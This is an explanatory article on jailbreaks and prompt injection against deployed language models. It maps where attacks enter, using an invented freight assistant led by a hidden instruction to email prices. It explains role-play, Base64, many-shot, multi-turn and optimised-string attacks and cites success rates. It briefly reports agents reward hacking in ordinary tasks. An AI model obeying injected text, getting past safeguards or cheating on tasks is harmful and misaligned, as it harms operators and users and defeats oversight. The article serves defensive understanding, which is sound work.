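# Where jailbreaks enter deployed language models: prompts, model, surrounding system and people

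## What is a jailbreak, and what is being attacked?

A jailbreak is a technique that makes an AI system do what its safeguards exist to prevent. These systems are mostly large language models, programs that take in text (often images and sound as well) and produce an answer piece by piece. Companies offer them as chat assistants, as components of other software and as agents that carry out tasks. Developers try to stop certain uses, such as getting help with chemical weapons or writing malware. A safeguard is any measure meant to stop such uses, including training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, limiting access and monitoring use. The word "jailbreak" comes from mobile phones, where it referred to removing restrictions on devices, particularly Apple's, as IBM's *AI jailbreak* explains. The comparison is slightly misleading because jailbreaking a phone involves altering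 its software, while most people who jailbreak a language model only send it text.

A good deal of measurement relies on a narrower definition. MLCommons, an industry consortium that builds shared benchmarks for AI, takes it from a draft update to ISO/IEC 22989, the international standard for AI vocabulary. The draft describes prompt injection as an input instruction whose content gets the system around the limits its designers set. When a user supplies the instruction, this is usually called jailbreaking, and the system ends up doing "something that its developers did not intend for it to do". Read literally, that phrase would include a lot of harmless improvisation. *AILuminate Security* (Goel, Parrish and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, narrows it to input from a user who intends to circumvent safety constraints and obtain restricted behaviour. According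 to the draft, nobody can prevent jailbreaks entirely. Voting on the amendment closed on 18 November 2025, and its wording may still change.

The narrow definition leaves out attacks that don't use prompts, such as downloading a model and retraining it until it stops refusing. Microsoft's definition, as Kumari relays it in *Explained*, includes them because it covers any technique that causes a system's safeguards to fail. The wider definition is better for judging a deployed system, because the damage is the same whichever method the attacker used. The narrow one matters for reading benchmark results, which often cover only user prompts.

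On either definition, what counts as a jailbreak depends on what the safeguards are for. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, does not try to stop people from extracting Claude's system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation), and it publishes those prompts itself. Extracting the prompt would be a jailbreak at a company that keeps its system prompt secret and trains its assistant not to reveal it.

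### Prompt injection, breaches and plain errors

A language model receives its operator's instructions, the user's question and any documents as one sequence of text. Nothing in how the model works guarantees that it will follow the operator and user but treat the documents only as information. Prompt injection exploits this weakness by putting instructions in the text that override those the system should follow. The injection is indirect when the instructions arrive in content the model processes, such as a web page, a tool's output or an image, rather than from the user.

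Goel and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the special case of prompt injection that targets safety policy. A job applicant who hides white text in a CV so that a screening model rates it highly has carried out an indirect prompt injection but not a jailbreak, because no rule against dangerous content has failed. The victim is the employer who uses the model, whereas in a typical jailbreak the user is the attacker. A filter that looks for dangerous subjects will miss this attack, because a sentence asking for a good rating contains nothing dangerous.

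In an ordinary software breach, the attacker exploits a coding error or a stolen password to gain access that the system's rules forbid. A jailbreak needs neither. The account can be valid and all the code can run as written, because the failure is in what the model produces. Kumari notes that a successful jailbreak does not by itself mean that anyone has hacked a company or stolen its data. Jailbreaks are also harder to fix. A programmer can often find and correct the faulty line of code behind a breach, but a jailbreak has no such line because the model's behaviour comes from billions of trained numbers.

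Then there are models that misbehave with no attacker present. To tell such errors from jailbreaks, a tester has to know how the model behaves when nobody is provoking it. MLCommons therefore begins its text benchmark with 1,200 prompts, spread over twelve categories of risk, under the conditions of a naive user with no hostile intent. It then applies known jailbreaks and reports the difference, which it calls the Resilience Gap:

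Resilience Gap = share of safe answers in ordinary use − share of safe answers under attack

If a model answers safely 90% of the time in ordinary use and 70% under attack, the attack accounts for the 20-point drop but not for the 10% of answers that were already unsafe. In the October 2025 results, all 39 text models scored lower under attack than in ordinary use, and MLCommons reports an average reduction in safety score of 19.81%. The finding that scores fell is more certain than the exact size of the reduction, because the automatic judge had a false-safe rate of 17.1% and a false-unsafe rate of 29.7%. All the models were open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so the figures do not carry over to commercial services with filters around the model.

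Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by a company that specialises in attacking AI models, also measures jailbreaks and indirect prompt injection separately from "reward hacking", where an agent cheats to complete an ordinary task. In its reports of November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Those runs contained no hostile prompts, so a filter for such prompts would not catch the cheating.

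### The path of one request

An invented freight company gives its office staff an assistant built on a language model. The company rents the model from a developer, which runs it on its own servers. The company has connected the model to two tools, which are functions of other software that the model can call: a search over the company's files and an email account. A clerk types a request to compare a haulier's new quotation with last year's and send the better terms to the accounts department. The sequence is simplified, but many commercial assistants have these parts in roughly this order.

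The clerk first signs in to an account issued by the freight company, which decides which files the account can open. The developer knows the freight company as a customer but may know nothing about the clerk. Both the company and the developer assume that the person at the keyboard is the account's owner.

The chat window is the company's software, but the clerk controls what goes into it, including the wording and attachments, and how many times to retry. Someone who connects a program directly to the developer's programming interface often has even more control. With many such interfaces, the caller sends the whole conversation each time, including the model's earlier answers, and the interface treats this history as genuine.

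The company's software places the system prompt before the clerk's message. The company writes this prompt to set out what the assistant is for and what it must not do, such as accept a contract. It relies on the model's training to give these instructions more weight than anything after them. The instructions are text like the rest, and no mechanism enforces them the way a file permission restricts access to a file.

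An input classifier now checks the message. This is a separate AI model that inspects text and blocks what it scores as dangerous. In this example, the developer trains it and decides how strict to make it. For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic set a wide "safety margin" on its cybersecurity classifiers, which blocks some benign requests so that fewer harmful ones get through. The classifier's weakness is that the text may not show whether a request is dangerous. Anthropic acknowledges that a security professional's authorised test and a criminal's intrusion can call for the same actions, and differ only in who is doing the work and with whose permission. It expects to block such requests until it has better ways of giving access only to people it knows to be legitimate.

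The clerk's message is harmless and passes to the model. The model's weights are the numbers, learned in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output. On a hosted service, the developer controls them. Fine-tuning adjusts the weights for some purpose by training the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Safety training uses such methods to make the model refuse harmful requests. It produces a strong tendency to refuse, but doesn't guarantee refusal in every case. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Anthropic, counts measures inside the model as model-level and those around it, such as classifiers, as system-level.

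The model's context window is the text it can take into account at one time. It already contains the system prompt and the clerk's message. The comparison requires the quotation, so the model calls the search tool, and the retrieved document goes into the same window. The haulier wrote this document, so it is the first text in the chain that did not come from the company, the developer or the clerk. It arrives after the input classifier has passed the clerk's message. Some systems also check retrieved text. Leaving out that check means assuming that a document contains information and no instructions.

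Next the model produces a second tool call, a piece of structured text that names the email tool and gives a recipient, a subject and a body. The company's software then sends the email with whatever permissions the company has granted, and it treats the call as the clerk's request. If the quotation contained a hidden instruction to send last year's prices to the haulier, and the model followed it, the email software would receive a well-formed request from an authorised assistant and carry it out.

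An output classifier, which also belongs to the developer, checks the model's answer, and in some systems its tool calls, before they take effect. It can catch harmful content only if that content is recognisable in the form the model produces. Kumari describes a variant under development at OpenAI that monitors the model's internal signals during generation and can interrupt a response or block a tool call.

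The last layer is monitoring, in which the developer's staff and software search stored conversations for patterns that no single message would reveal. Anthropic lists this offline monitoring as one of its layers of defense, alongside classifiers, access controls and safety training. Monitoring depends on complete records and on accounts that correspond to real people. The developer can close an account as a result, but only after the email has been sent.

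An attack surface is any part of this chain through which an attacker can influence what the assistant does. These parts fall into four groups: what the user sends, the model, the software and data around it, and the people involved.

### Who attacks, with what access, and how often it works

The clerk can try fifty wordings and read each answer, while the haulier can write one document and may never learn what the assistant did with it. A threat model specifies who the attacker is, what they can reach, what they want and what resources they have. Without one, the claim that a defence works is incomplete, because a defence that stops the haulier may not stop the clerk.

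Security researchers distinguish between black-box and white-box access. *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), defines a black-box attacker as one who can only send inputs and observe outputs, including refusals, though they may adjust their prompts as they go and practise on a substitute model. A white-box attacker has access to the model's architecture, its parameters (the weights) and its gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would shift the output. White-box attackers can therefore calculate how to improve an attack, while black-box attackers have to rely on trial and error. The clerk has black-box access, and anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model has white-box access to it. Most of the attacks in the survey work with black-box access, which makes them a practical threat to hosted services. The survey's threat model excludes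 attackers who can fine-tune the model, reach its training data or write the opening of its answer, so it doesn't test those attacks.

Xu and colleagues also give the jailbreak a formal shape. Call the plain harmful request P, the attacker's way of disguising it T, and the model M. The model receives T(P) and returns the answer M(T(P)). The attack succeeds if

Judge(M(T(P)), P) = true,

where the judge is a person or program that decides whether the answer fulfils the intent of the request. The judge compares the answer with P, the original request, because the disguise may have changed the wording too much for the intent to be recognisable.

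The attack success rate is the share of attempts that succeed by this test, and it depends heavily on what counts as one attempt. Gray Swan counted 157,308 successes in 5.7 million attempts (2.8%) in its Arena, where volunteers compete for prizes by attacking models. Of the 4,508 participants, 1,179 (26%) succeeded at least once. If each attempt had an independent 2.8% chance of success, fifteen attempts would give about a 35% chance of at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, since attackers learn from refusals and some models are much weaker than others. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives Gray Swan's prompt-injection results as 2.3% for Gemini 4 Argon and 94.3% for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. Those are rates of compromise within fifteen attacks, so the 2.3% should not be compared with the Arena's 2.8% per attempt.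 Xu and colleagues add that an attack with a high success rate may still fail to reproduce consistently, and that two attacks with similar rates may exploit different weaknesses and so need different defences.

### What changes when the model can act

If a jailbreak gets a text-only chatbot to explain something dangerous, somebody still has to understand the explanation, judge whether it is correct and act on it before it can do harm. The damage depends largely on how much the answer added to what that person could already do. An agent, which uses tools to carry out tasks with limited supervision, removes some of those steps. Kumari reports that Microsoft advises judging an incident by its consequences, such as unauthorised access or automated actions, and not by the technique alone.

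In the freight example, the possible harm depends on the permission the company gave the assistant, even when the model and the hidden instruction are the same. If the assistant has no email tool, the instruction in the quotation can at worst spoil the comparison or put something odd on the clerk's screen, where the clerk might notice it. If it has the tool, it can send last year's prices to the haulier before anyone has read anything. The jailbreak or injection is then also harder to distinguish from an ordinary breach, because private data has left through the company's own mail system, although nobody broke into it.

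For this reason, some of the most useful protections for agents do not depend on the model behaving well. Kumari lists limits on what an agent may do and human approval for sensitive tasks. If the clerk had to confirm every message to an outside address, they could block the injected email's attack, provided they read the confirmation screen. But an assistant that asks before every step saves little work, and people who see the same prompt forty times a day tend to click through it.

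## How are attacks sorted by where they enter?

The main reason to sort attacks by where they enter is that the entry point usually determines who can fix the weakness and gives some idea of how long the fix will take. Two attacks can both leak a company's prices but need quite different fixes. If a haulier's hidden instruction tells the model to email the prices, a confirmation screen can stop the email. The screen won't stop someone who has logged in with the clerk's password, because that person will confirm the email.

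### The four surfaces

The *input surface* is what the user sends to the model: text, images, audio and the earlier turns of the conversation. Attackers need to control only their own messages, which takes an account or sometimes just a public chat window. *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024) notes that in consumer applications they usually cannot edit the prompt that surrounds their text. They mostly need patience. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) lists a separate kind of attacker who sends many queries and adjusts them based on the responses, and pairs this attacker with two defenses, query throttling and anomaly detection.

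The developer is responsible for most repairs to this surface. It can tighten a classifier without changing the model, but teaching the model to refuse a new kind of disguised request means training it further and retesting everything else it does. Nobody appears to have published a comparison of repair times across the four surfaces, so any estimate of speed has to be inferred from what must change.

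The *model surface* consists of the weights, the training data and the way the model generates its output. An attacker needs a downloaded copy of the model, a fine-tuning service that accepts their examples, or a way to slip material into the training data. On a hosted service, the developer can withdraw a corrupted version as soon as it finds one. Nobody can recall copies of an open-weight model that people have already downloaded, and releasing a safer version doesn't change those copies.

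The *system surface* is everything around the model, including the system prompt, retrieved documents, tools, memory, filters and the programming interface. An attacker may not need an account, only the ability to write to a web page, email or code repository that the assistant reads. The company that assembled the assistant can often contain the damage within hours by removing a permission. However, *PIAtlas*, a classification of prompt injections (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), reports broad agreement that developers can contain prompt injection but not solve it, and notes that OpenAI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have said so publicly since late 2025.

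The *human-social surface* covers persuasion, false identity and the deception or misconduct of people. The attacker has to control what somebody believes or already be an insider with legitimate access. *LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, includes phishing and malware that steal the credentials of users or developers. A developer's credentials can give access to the training data and code as well as the assistant. An administrator can close a compromised account in minutes once someone notices the theft, but a thief who asks ordinary questions about the company's files looks much like the legitimate user. If the attacker has persuaded the model rather than a person, the developer has to fix the problem, so no single party is responsible for the whole surface.

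No single source is clearly the first to use this four-way division, though parts of it are older. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* (2023) combines a general list of attacks with a breakdown by the people involved: users, the model's stakeholders and third parties. *From LLMs to MLLMs to Agents* (2025) sorts jailbreaks by the level at which the attacker intervenes: the prompt, inference (the running of the model) or the model itself. It places retrieved documents under inference.

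### One rule and six cases

An attack belongs to the surface of the first component whose trusted state the attacker changes. A component's trusted state is whatever the rest of the system relies on without rechecking. For instance, the model relies on a retrieved document containing information rather than instructions, and a company relies on a clerk's account being under that clerk's control.

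Preparation done outside the deployed system does not affect how an attack is sorted. If someone spends a week refining a prompt on a downloaded model at home and then pastes it into the freight company's chat window, the attack still enters through the input surface.

| Attack | What the attacker changes first | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| A forbidden request in a cipher or other encoding | The user's message | Input |
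| A web page with hidden instructions | The content that the assistant retrieves | System |
| A paid fine-tuning job with harmful examples | The training data, and through it the weights | Model |
| A stolen account | The link between the account and its owner | Human-social |
| A false claim to be a security tester | The user's message, by means of a social cue | Human-social, with the prompt as delivery route |
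| An image carrying text | The user's attachment, or the retrieved content | Input or system, depending on who supplied it |

As the web page example shows, "first" means first within the deployed system. The page's author may own it and have every right to edit it. The classification depends on the copy in the model's context window, which the system treats as content to read rather than instructions to follow.

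In the fine-tuning case, the customer has a genuine, paid account and uses the service as the developer designed it. Nothing in the surrounding software has gone wrong. The first harmful change is to the training examples, so the case belongs with the model even though the customer never sees its weights.

The stolen account is human-social if the thief tricked the clerk into giving up the password. If the thief instead used a flaw in the login software, the first change was to the system surface. The developer would see the same strange login in both cases, but the distinction is still useful because a software patch doesn't stop a clerk from answering phishing emails.

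Applied strictly, the rule would put the false security tester under input, with the cipher, because the attack arrives as a prompt. The four-surface scheme makes an exception because the attack works through a social cue and needs a different fix. A developer can decode a cipher before the classifier reads it, but decoding can't show whether a plainly worded claim about someone's job is true. Damianakis and Psounis list two remedies for this kind of attack: training the model to be harder to persuade, and checking the person's authority outside the prompt. *Talk is (Not) Cheap* (2026) also groups persuasion, role-play and social engineering under deceptive or psychological manipulation. Because of the exception, anyone counting attacks must record the delivery route separately or risk counting the false tester under two surfaces.

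The same image of text can be either kind of attack. It counts as input if the clerk uploads it to get a forbidden request past a text filter, and as part of the system surface if the haulier places it in a quotation that the assistant later retrieves.

### Where the rule strains

The word "trusted" fits the input surface least well. The company lets the clerk type anything, so a disguised request changes only what the clerk was allowed to change. The rule therefore works only if the conversation counts as a separate component. Otherwise, one could argue that nothing trusted has changed until the model misbehaves, which would make every jailbreak an attack on the model.

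Attachments are also hard to classify. Suppose the clerk, in good faith, attaches the haulier's quotation to a message instead of asking the assistant to search for it. The user has now sent the hidden instruction but is still the victim. Damianakis and Psounis, summarising several vendors' documents, give no authority to instructions in uploaded files or in text that the user merely quotes. This supports putting the haulier's quotation under the system surface with other people's documents, but it is a judgement call, and a tester who treats every attachment as user input will count attacks differently.

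A harder problem is that attackers can chain attacks together. *A Security Risk Taxonomy for Prompt-Based Interaction With Large Language Models* gives an example in which an attacker manipulates a model into revealing sensitive details about a company's key people, has it write a phishing email to one of them, and then gets into the company's systems. By the rule, the whole chain is an input attack. This correctly describes where the chain began, but it doesn't help the company much, because its own defences failed at the end. It makes sense to keep the first surface as the entry point and record the surface of each later step beside it.

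### Sorting by mechanism: one category or several?

A benchmark designer has a different problem from the freight company. They must pick a manageable set of prompts out of endless possible ones, and "input surface" is far too broad a label for that. The most developed answer is version 0.7 of the MLCommons jailbreak methodology, which Maple, Tapwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks*, published in February. They sort attacks by how a single message manipulates the model, under four headings:

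- Perturbation changes the spelling or wording of a request while keeping its meaning. It includes edits made by hand for one prompt and edits designed for reuse across many.
- Encoding Abuse hides the request in another representation, such as a cipher, invisible characters or a rigid data format.
- Overt Carriers openly tell the model to drop its rules or take on a persona.
- Composition & Ordering relies on how the parts of a message fit together, for instance a harmful core inside a harmless setting.

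Every attack gets exactly one place in the scheme. Maple and colleagues drafted a tree of categories and then tried to place attacks from the literature on it. When an attack fitted two branches or none, they first tightened the definitions, and split or merged branches only if that failed. They stopped when every collected attack had a single place and another round left the tree's structure unchanged. Each fork uses one criterion, so that independent annotators should classify an attack the same way.

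This strictness matters because success rates per category are hard to interpret if one prompt counts under two headings. And if the categories shift between releases, nobody can tell whether a model has improved or the mixture of attacks has changed. Maple and colleagues chose six requirements to suit this kind of benchmark, so it is not very impressive that their scheme meets all six while none of the eight earlier prompt-focused schemes they compare does.

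They also exclude multi-turn conversations, interference with training, flaws in the surrounding infrastructure, injection through documents or tools, and attacks that depend mainly on deceiving people. Apart from multi-turn conversations, which belong to the input surface, these exclusions roughly match the other three surfaces. The scheme has not yet produced scores. MLCommons presents it as a foundation, not a benchmark release, and Maple and colleagues withheld comparative results because they had not yet analysed how reliably the automatic judge performs on each type of attack.

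Prompts that mix several techniques without a dominant one are also outside the scheme for now, and they may be common. In *PIAtlas* (October 2026), Damianakis and Psounis gathered 444,498 distinct attack instructions from twenty public datasets and had a language model label 8,663 of them, allowing several labels for each. Only 38.3% of the 4,663 that came from curated benchmarks fell into a single class. The median attack combined two classes and three narrower techniques. This doesn't refute the one-category approach, since the collection consists of prompt injections and the class boundaries are different. Many of the combinations are also just a command plus one other technique, because the three most common pairs all include the class for manipulating the instruction itself, which covers even a plain command. Still, assigning each attack to one category would lose information in most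 of these cases.

The six classes of *PIAtlas* follow from a simple question: if the attacker's request stays fixed, what else in the text can they change to make the model comply? Damianakis and Psounis answer that they can change:

- the instruction itself,
- its apparent source,
- how legible it is to a filter,
- the reason given for complying,
- the situation in which the model believes it is acting,
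- the form that the response must take.

A false claim of authority in ordinary prose gives the model a false reason to comply, while the same claim formatted as a system message misrepresents its source. The two call for different defences. A comparison of the six classes with 1,488 categories from 44 earlier schemes showed no need for a seventh, though the paper describes the number as a working approximation. When the first author repeated the labelling on 300 records without seeing the model's answers, the agreement score for classes was 0.97 out of 1, but a check by one author is limited evidence of consistency.

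*PIAtlas* deliberately leaves out how the text reached the model. An instruction gets the same class whether the clerk types it or the haulier hides it in a document, and text in an image counts as text. A tester can use the scheme to see which kinds of wording a test set lacks, but the freight company would still need the four surfaces to decide whether to look at its chat window or its search tool.

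### Sorting by technique, origin and interaction

Hong, Wu and colleagues (2025, revised 2026), in *Systematizing LLM Prompt Security*, cover 272 studies and divide attacks first by the attacker's access, black-box or white-box, and then by technique. They let labels overlap because a single label would hide combinations. Linked classifications of defences and model weaknesses help researchers compare methods, but the scheme is less suited to sorting attacks by where they enter. Poisoned retrieval sources appear in the black-box half, among ways of bypassing defences. Malicious fine-tuning appears under white-box attacks, which fits someone who has downloaded a model better than a customer of a hosted service. Hong and colleagues also tested 20 attacks on 11 models and found that excluding a single method could reverse one category's advantage over another. A ranking of categories may therefore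 depend more on which attacks a researcher included than on the categories themselves.

In *From Attack Surfaces to Actual Operations* (2026), Zhou, Sun and Meng sort 43 text-based methods by when the weakness they exploit arose, which is useful to someone planning repairs to a model. Some weaknesses come from training, either because the model saw few examples of a certain kind of request (in a rarely used language, for example) or because it learned to imitate human patterns of behaviour. Others come from how the model runs. Long or distracting text can draw its attention away from the harmful part of a request, and once it has begun an answer it tends to continue without reconsidering. Zhou and colleagues use the origin to decide whether a defender should step in during training or while the model is in use. An attack on a "training-derived" weakness may involve only a prompt, with no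 tampering with the training itself.

Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, group attacks by the direction of influence between data and models, which puts data poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreak prompts in one class. This grouping suits their aim of tracing how one kind of compromise leads to another. It is little help in deciding who should fix what, because the same class includes both typing into a chat window and altering the model's weights.

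A scheme based on prompts alone cannot show what an attack on an agent reaches after it gets in. In *Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (September 2026) classify 116 attacks and separate the entry point from the attacker's objective. They sort black-box attacks by the interaction they target: between user and agent, within the agent's planning and reasoning, or between the agent and its tools, its memory or other agents. Sorting attacks this way helps reveal damage hidden by a harmless-looking final answer, because an agent may have misused a tool or stored something dangerous before a filter cleans up its reply.

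But an attack can enter through one interaction and target another. Mia and colleagues place MINJA, an attack that plants false material in an agent's memory, under interactions between agent and memory. The attacker plants the material using only ordinary queries, and the agent retrieves it in a later interaction. MINJA is an input attack under the four-surface rule. A company that wants to stop it would need both labels, because screening queries and checking what the agent stores are separate jobs.

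## How do prompts get past a model's safeguards?

Many explanations of why prompt attacks work start from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which argued that safety training fails in two ways. The goal of being helpful competes with the goal of refusing, and safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the model can understand.

### Two failures of safety training

Developers train a chat model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large collection of writing. Later stages teach it to follow instructions and to refuse some of them. One way to get past these refusals is to word a request so that refusing would go against what the model learned in the rest of its training. Wei and colleagues call this failure *competing objectives*.

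An attacker can ask the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic yes. The instruction looks harmless, so the model follows it. Each piece of the answer depends on what the model has already written, and in ordinary writing a refusal rarely follows an enthusiastic yes, so the model tends to go on and answer. This attack got harmful answers from OpenAI's GPT-4 on seven of 32 requests (22%). When the researchers replaced the enthusiastic opening with a plain greeting, it worked on only two (6%). The prompts were otherwise alike, so the wording of the opening probably made the difference, although these counts are small.

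Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the training formula for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model on which GPT-4 builds. In simplified form, training tries to maximise

how much people prefer the answer − drift from the earlier model + skill at predicting ordinary text

Only the first term can reward a refusal. The other two terms keep the model close to its earlier state, in which it would continue almost any text. A larger model trained on this formula would face the same trade-off. Developers have changed their methods since 2023, so the formula is partly out of date, but any model trained both to help and to refuse still has to balance those goals.

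The second failure is *mismatched generalization*. Pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does, so a model can understand kinds of requests that it never learned to refuse. *Jailbroken* gives the example of Base64, which writes data as a string of letters and digits. GPT-4 could read it and gave harmful answers to 34% of requests when both the question and the answer were encoded. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo gave harmful answers to only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the input. Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

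They could not inspect the training of GPT-4 or Claude, so they inferred both failures from the models' behaviour. Later work has mostly extended the idea. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies it to models that also take images. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls it a hypothesis, and refines it by considering which domains of language each stage of training covered. Research on why the same jailbreak works on different models challenges the idea most directly, because it suggests that a gap in safety training may not be the whole cause.

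### Stories, ciphers and very long prompts

Fictional framing places a harmful request inside a story, a role or an imagined experiment. It relies mainly on competing objectives, since a model that has agreed to play a character would have to break character to refuse. *Guarding the Guardrails* (Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues, 2026) notes that attackers often combine role play with other framings. It treats persuasion, such as citing a made-up expert, as a separate family.

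A more capable model can write a more detailed role-play scene, but it may also be better at detecting the scene's purpose. In the 2023 tests, the most successful role-play prompt worked on 97% of requests to GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% to GPT-4 and none to Claude v1.3. There was evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play. That training had a drawback, because the model also refused a harmless request presented in the same way. A classifier on the output is a more direct defence, since it can check whether the answer contains usable instructions, regardless of the story. It still has to distinguish a crime in a plot from a working method, and it will sometimes block a thriller writer.

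Encoding and translation exploit mismatched generalization, which means that the model can understand requests in forms its safety training didn't cover. Attackers use ciphers, deliberate misspellings, words broken into fragments and languages that are rare in the training data. Until safety training catches up, a more capable model gives attackers more options, because it may not have learned to refuse in each new code or language it understands.

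The main defence is to decode or translate both the prompt and the answer before a classifier checks them. A filter that can't decode the text will miss harmful content whatever its threshold. On GPT-4, encoding both the question and the answer worked on 34% of requests, compared with 9% for encoding only the question and 6% for encoding only the answer. A company could also block all encoded text. This would make little difference to the freight company, whose clerks have no reason to write in cipher, but it would make a programming assistant much less useful, since programmers work with encoded data all day.

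Many-shot prompting fills a single prompt with many examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests. Language models can pick up a pattern from examples in the prompt without any change to their weights, which is why a clerk can paste in three completed customs forms and get a fourth in the same style. In an attack, the model's tendency to continue the pattern competes with its tendency to refuse. If safety training used mostly short prompts, the attack prompt is also unlike most of the prompts in that training.

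A longer context window gives the attacker room for more examples, and a model that learns better from examples should follow them more closely. Both expectations follow from how the technique works, but they don't show how large the effect is on a current model. Giarrusso and colleagues distinguish this technique from context saturation, in which the attacker buries one request in a prompt that nearly fills the window. Context saturation relies on the prompt's length, which may make the model behave unpredictably. A classifier that reads the entire prompt could catch either attack. Capping prompt length would be simpler, but customers often pay for long contexts so they can submit long documents.

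### Escalation over several turns

In a multi-turn jailbreak, the attacker starts with acceptable questions and moves towards the forbidden one, adjusting to the model's replies. The attacker can also split the task into parts that each look harmless. *Intent-Oriented Systematization of Multi-Turn LLM Jailbreaks* (Li, Wulianghai and colleagues, 2026) reviews 45 such methods and connects many of them to a model's tendency to stay consistent with the conversation so far and to give recent text more weight. Both tendencies are useful in normal conversation, so this is largely a case of competing objectives. Safety training that concentrates on single messages would add a mismatch, because these attacks are spread over several messages.

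In controlled experiments by Li and colleagues, the success of attacks over long conversations depended more on how deliberately the attacker arranged the steps than on equivalent increases in length or number of queries. They ran these experiments only on attacks that follow a single line of conversation. For attacks that split a task between separate conversations, they argue from the structure of the attack that no check on one conversation can examine the whole task.

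Wei, Lee and Erichson (2026), in *Multiple Turns, Short Horizons*, asked how much of a successful conversation the attacker actually needed. (This Wei is not the first author of *Jailbroken*.) They took the attacker's messages from a finished attack, removed the earliest ones and sent the rest, unchanged, in a new conversation where the model wrote fresh replies. The *effective horizon* is the smallest number of final messages that recovers about the same score from the judge. Dividing it by the original number of messages gives a ratio:

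effective-horizon ratio = final messages needed ÷ messages originally sent

A ratio of 1 means the attacker needed the whole conversation. In the largest test, 111 successful five-turn attacks had an average ratio of 0.51. For two-turn attacks, the averages were 0.73 and 0.68 with two automated attackers. Since a two-turn attack can only score 0.5 or 1, more than half of those attacks worked with the last message alone. The earlier messages may still have helped the attacker find the later ones, so the result doesn't show that conversation is unnecessary.

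If the last message is often enough on its own to get the harmful answer, a check on that message or its answer has a chance to stop the attack. This complicates the claim by Li and colleagues that safeguards limited to a single turn are structurally insufficient. But a message can be enough without looking dangerous, and when the last message isn't enough on its own, a classifier needs at least part of the history. The natural defence is to check the whole conversation as well as each message. To catch an attack spread over several conversations, the developer has to link them, which is difficult if the attacker uses several accounts.

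Wei, Lee and Erichson also measured success on 159 harmful behaviours. The automated multi-turn attackers included ActorBreaker and X-Teaming, which divides planning, execution, checking and rewriting among several AI agents. After five turns, ActorBreaker and X-Teaming each continued their failed conversations for five more.

| Model | X-Teaming, 5 turns | X-Teaming, up to 10 turns | ActorBreaker, 5 turns | ActorBreaker, up to 10 turns |
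|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 80.5% | 90.6% | 32.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.9% | 81.1% | 37.1% | 57.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 46.5% | 54.7% | 26.4% | 46.5% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 23.9% | 34.0% | 11.3% | 15.7% |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 15.1% | 18.2% | 13.2% | 23.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 13.8% | 22.0% | 8.2% | 15.1% |

The success rate of multi-turn attacks varies widely with both the model and the attack. Against Llama-3.3-70B, X-Teaming succeeded more than twice as often as ActorBreaker within five turns. A claim that a model resists multi-turn attacks therefore means little unless it specifies the attack and the number of turns.

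Other studies disagree about how much the extra turns contribute. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares single prompts with conversations of two to six turns that pursue the same harmful aims, and finds that conversations expose more weaknesses. The benchmark sorts its conversations by the number of turns a successful jailbreak took, which may favour the conversations over the newly generated single prompts. In *ADVERSA* (2026), the attacker succeeded in two of five conversations with Claude Opus 4.6 and one of five with Gemini 3.1 Pro, each time in the first round. Only one conversation in the study showed an attacker changing its approach after a refusal and then succeeding. Five conversations per model are too few to give useful estimates of success rates, but they show that a "multi-turn" success may have used only one turn.

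*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) does not compare published multi-turn success rates because studies use different requests, turn limits, model versions, judges and stopping rules. Studies may also define success differently, as either one harmful reply or a completed harmful task. *MT-JailBench* (2026) adds that a method can score higher only because it was allowed more searching, and recommends testing the parts of an attack separately.

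### Machine-optimised text, images and sound

Some attackers use software to find the wording. The program makes small changes to a string of text and keeps those that make a compliant answer more likely. The resulting string often looks like gibberish. It can get past safeguards both because it leads the model to begin its answer in a way that makes refusal unlikely and because it resembles nothing in the model's safety training.

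A program that searches for a string to bypass a model's safeguards needs feedback, which can come from the model's internal gradients, the probabilities some interfaces return with an answer, or a substitute model the attacker controls. Withholding those probabilities makes the search harder. A more capable model is not obviously safer, because the search uses the model's numerical response to the text, and the text doesn't have to make sense. A longer context leaves more room for such a string, although many attacks need only a short string.

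A filter can flag gibberish prompts because they don't resemble any language. A defender can also alter the input slightly before the model reads it, which may break a finely tuned string. Xu and colleagues rate six of the nine methods in this family as low in variety, meaning that they produce fewer than ten versions of a given request. They give the highest variety rating to all six methods in which another language model writes and revises the attack. Those prompts are ordinary prose, so a gibberish filter is little use against them, and the defender has to judge what the request and the answer mean.

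A model may understand a request in an image without refusing it, even if it would refuse the same request as text. *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) also describes changes to an image that people can't see but that mislead the model. Improving a model's ability to read images helps the first kind of attack but may not help the second. One defence in the paper uses a second vision model to judge whether the answer is harmful. A system can also extract any text from an image and send it through the text classifier, which addresses written requests but not invisible changes to the image.

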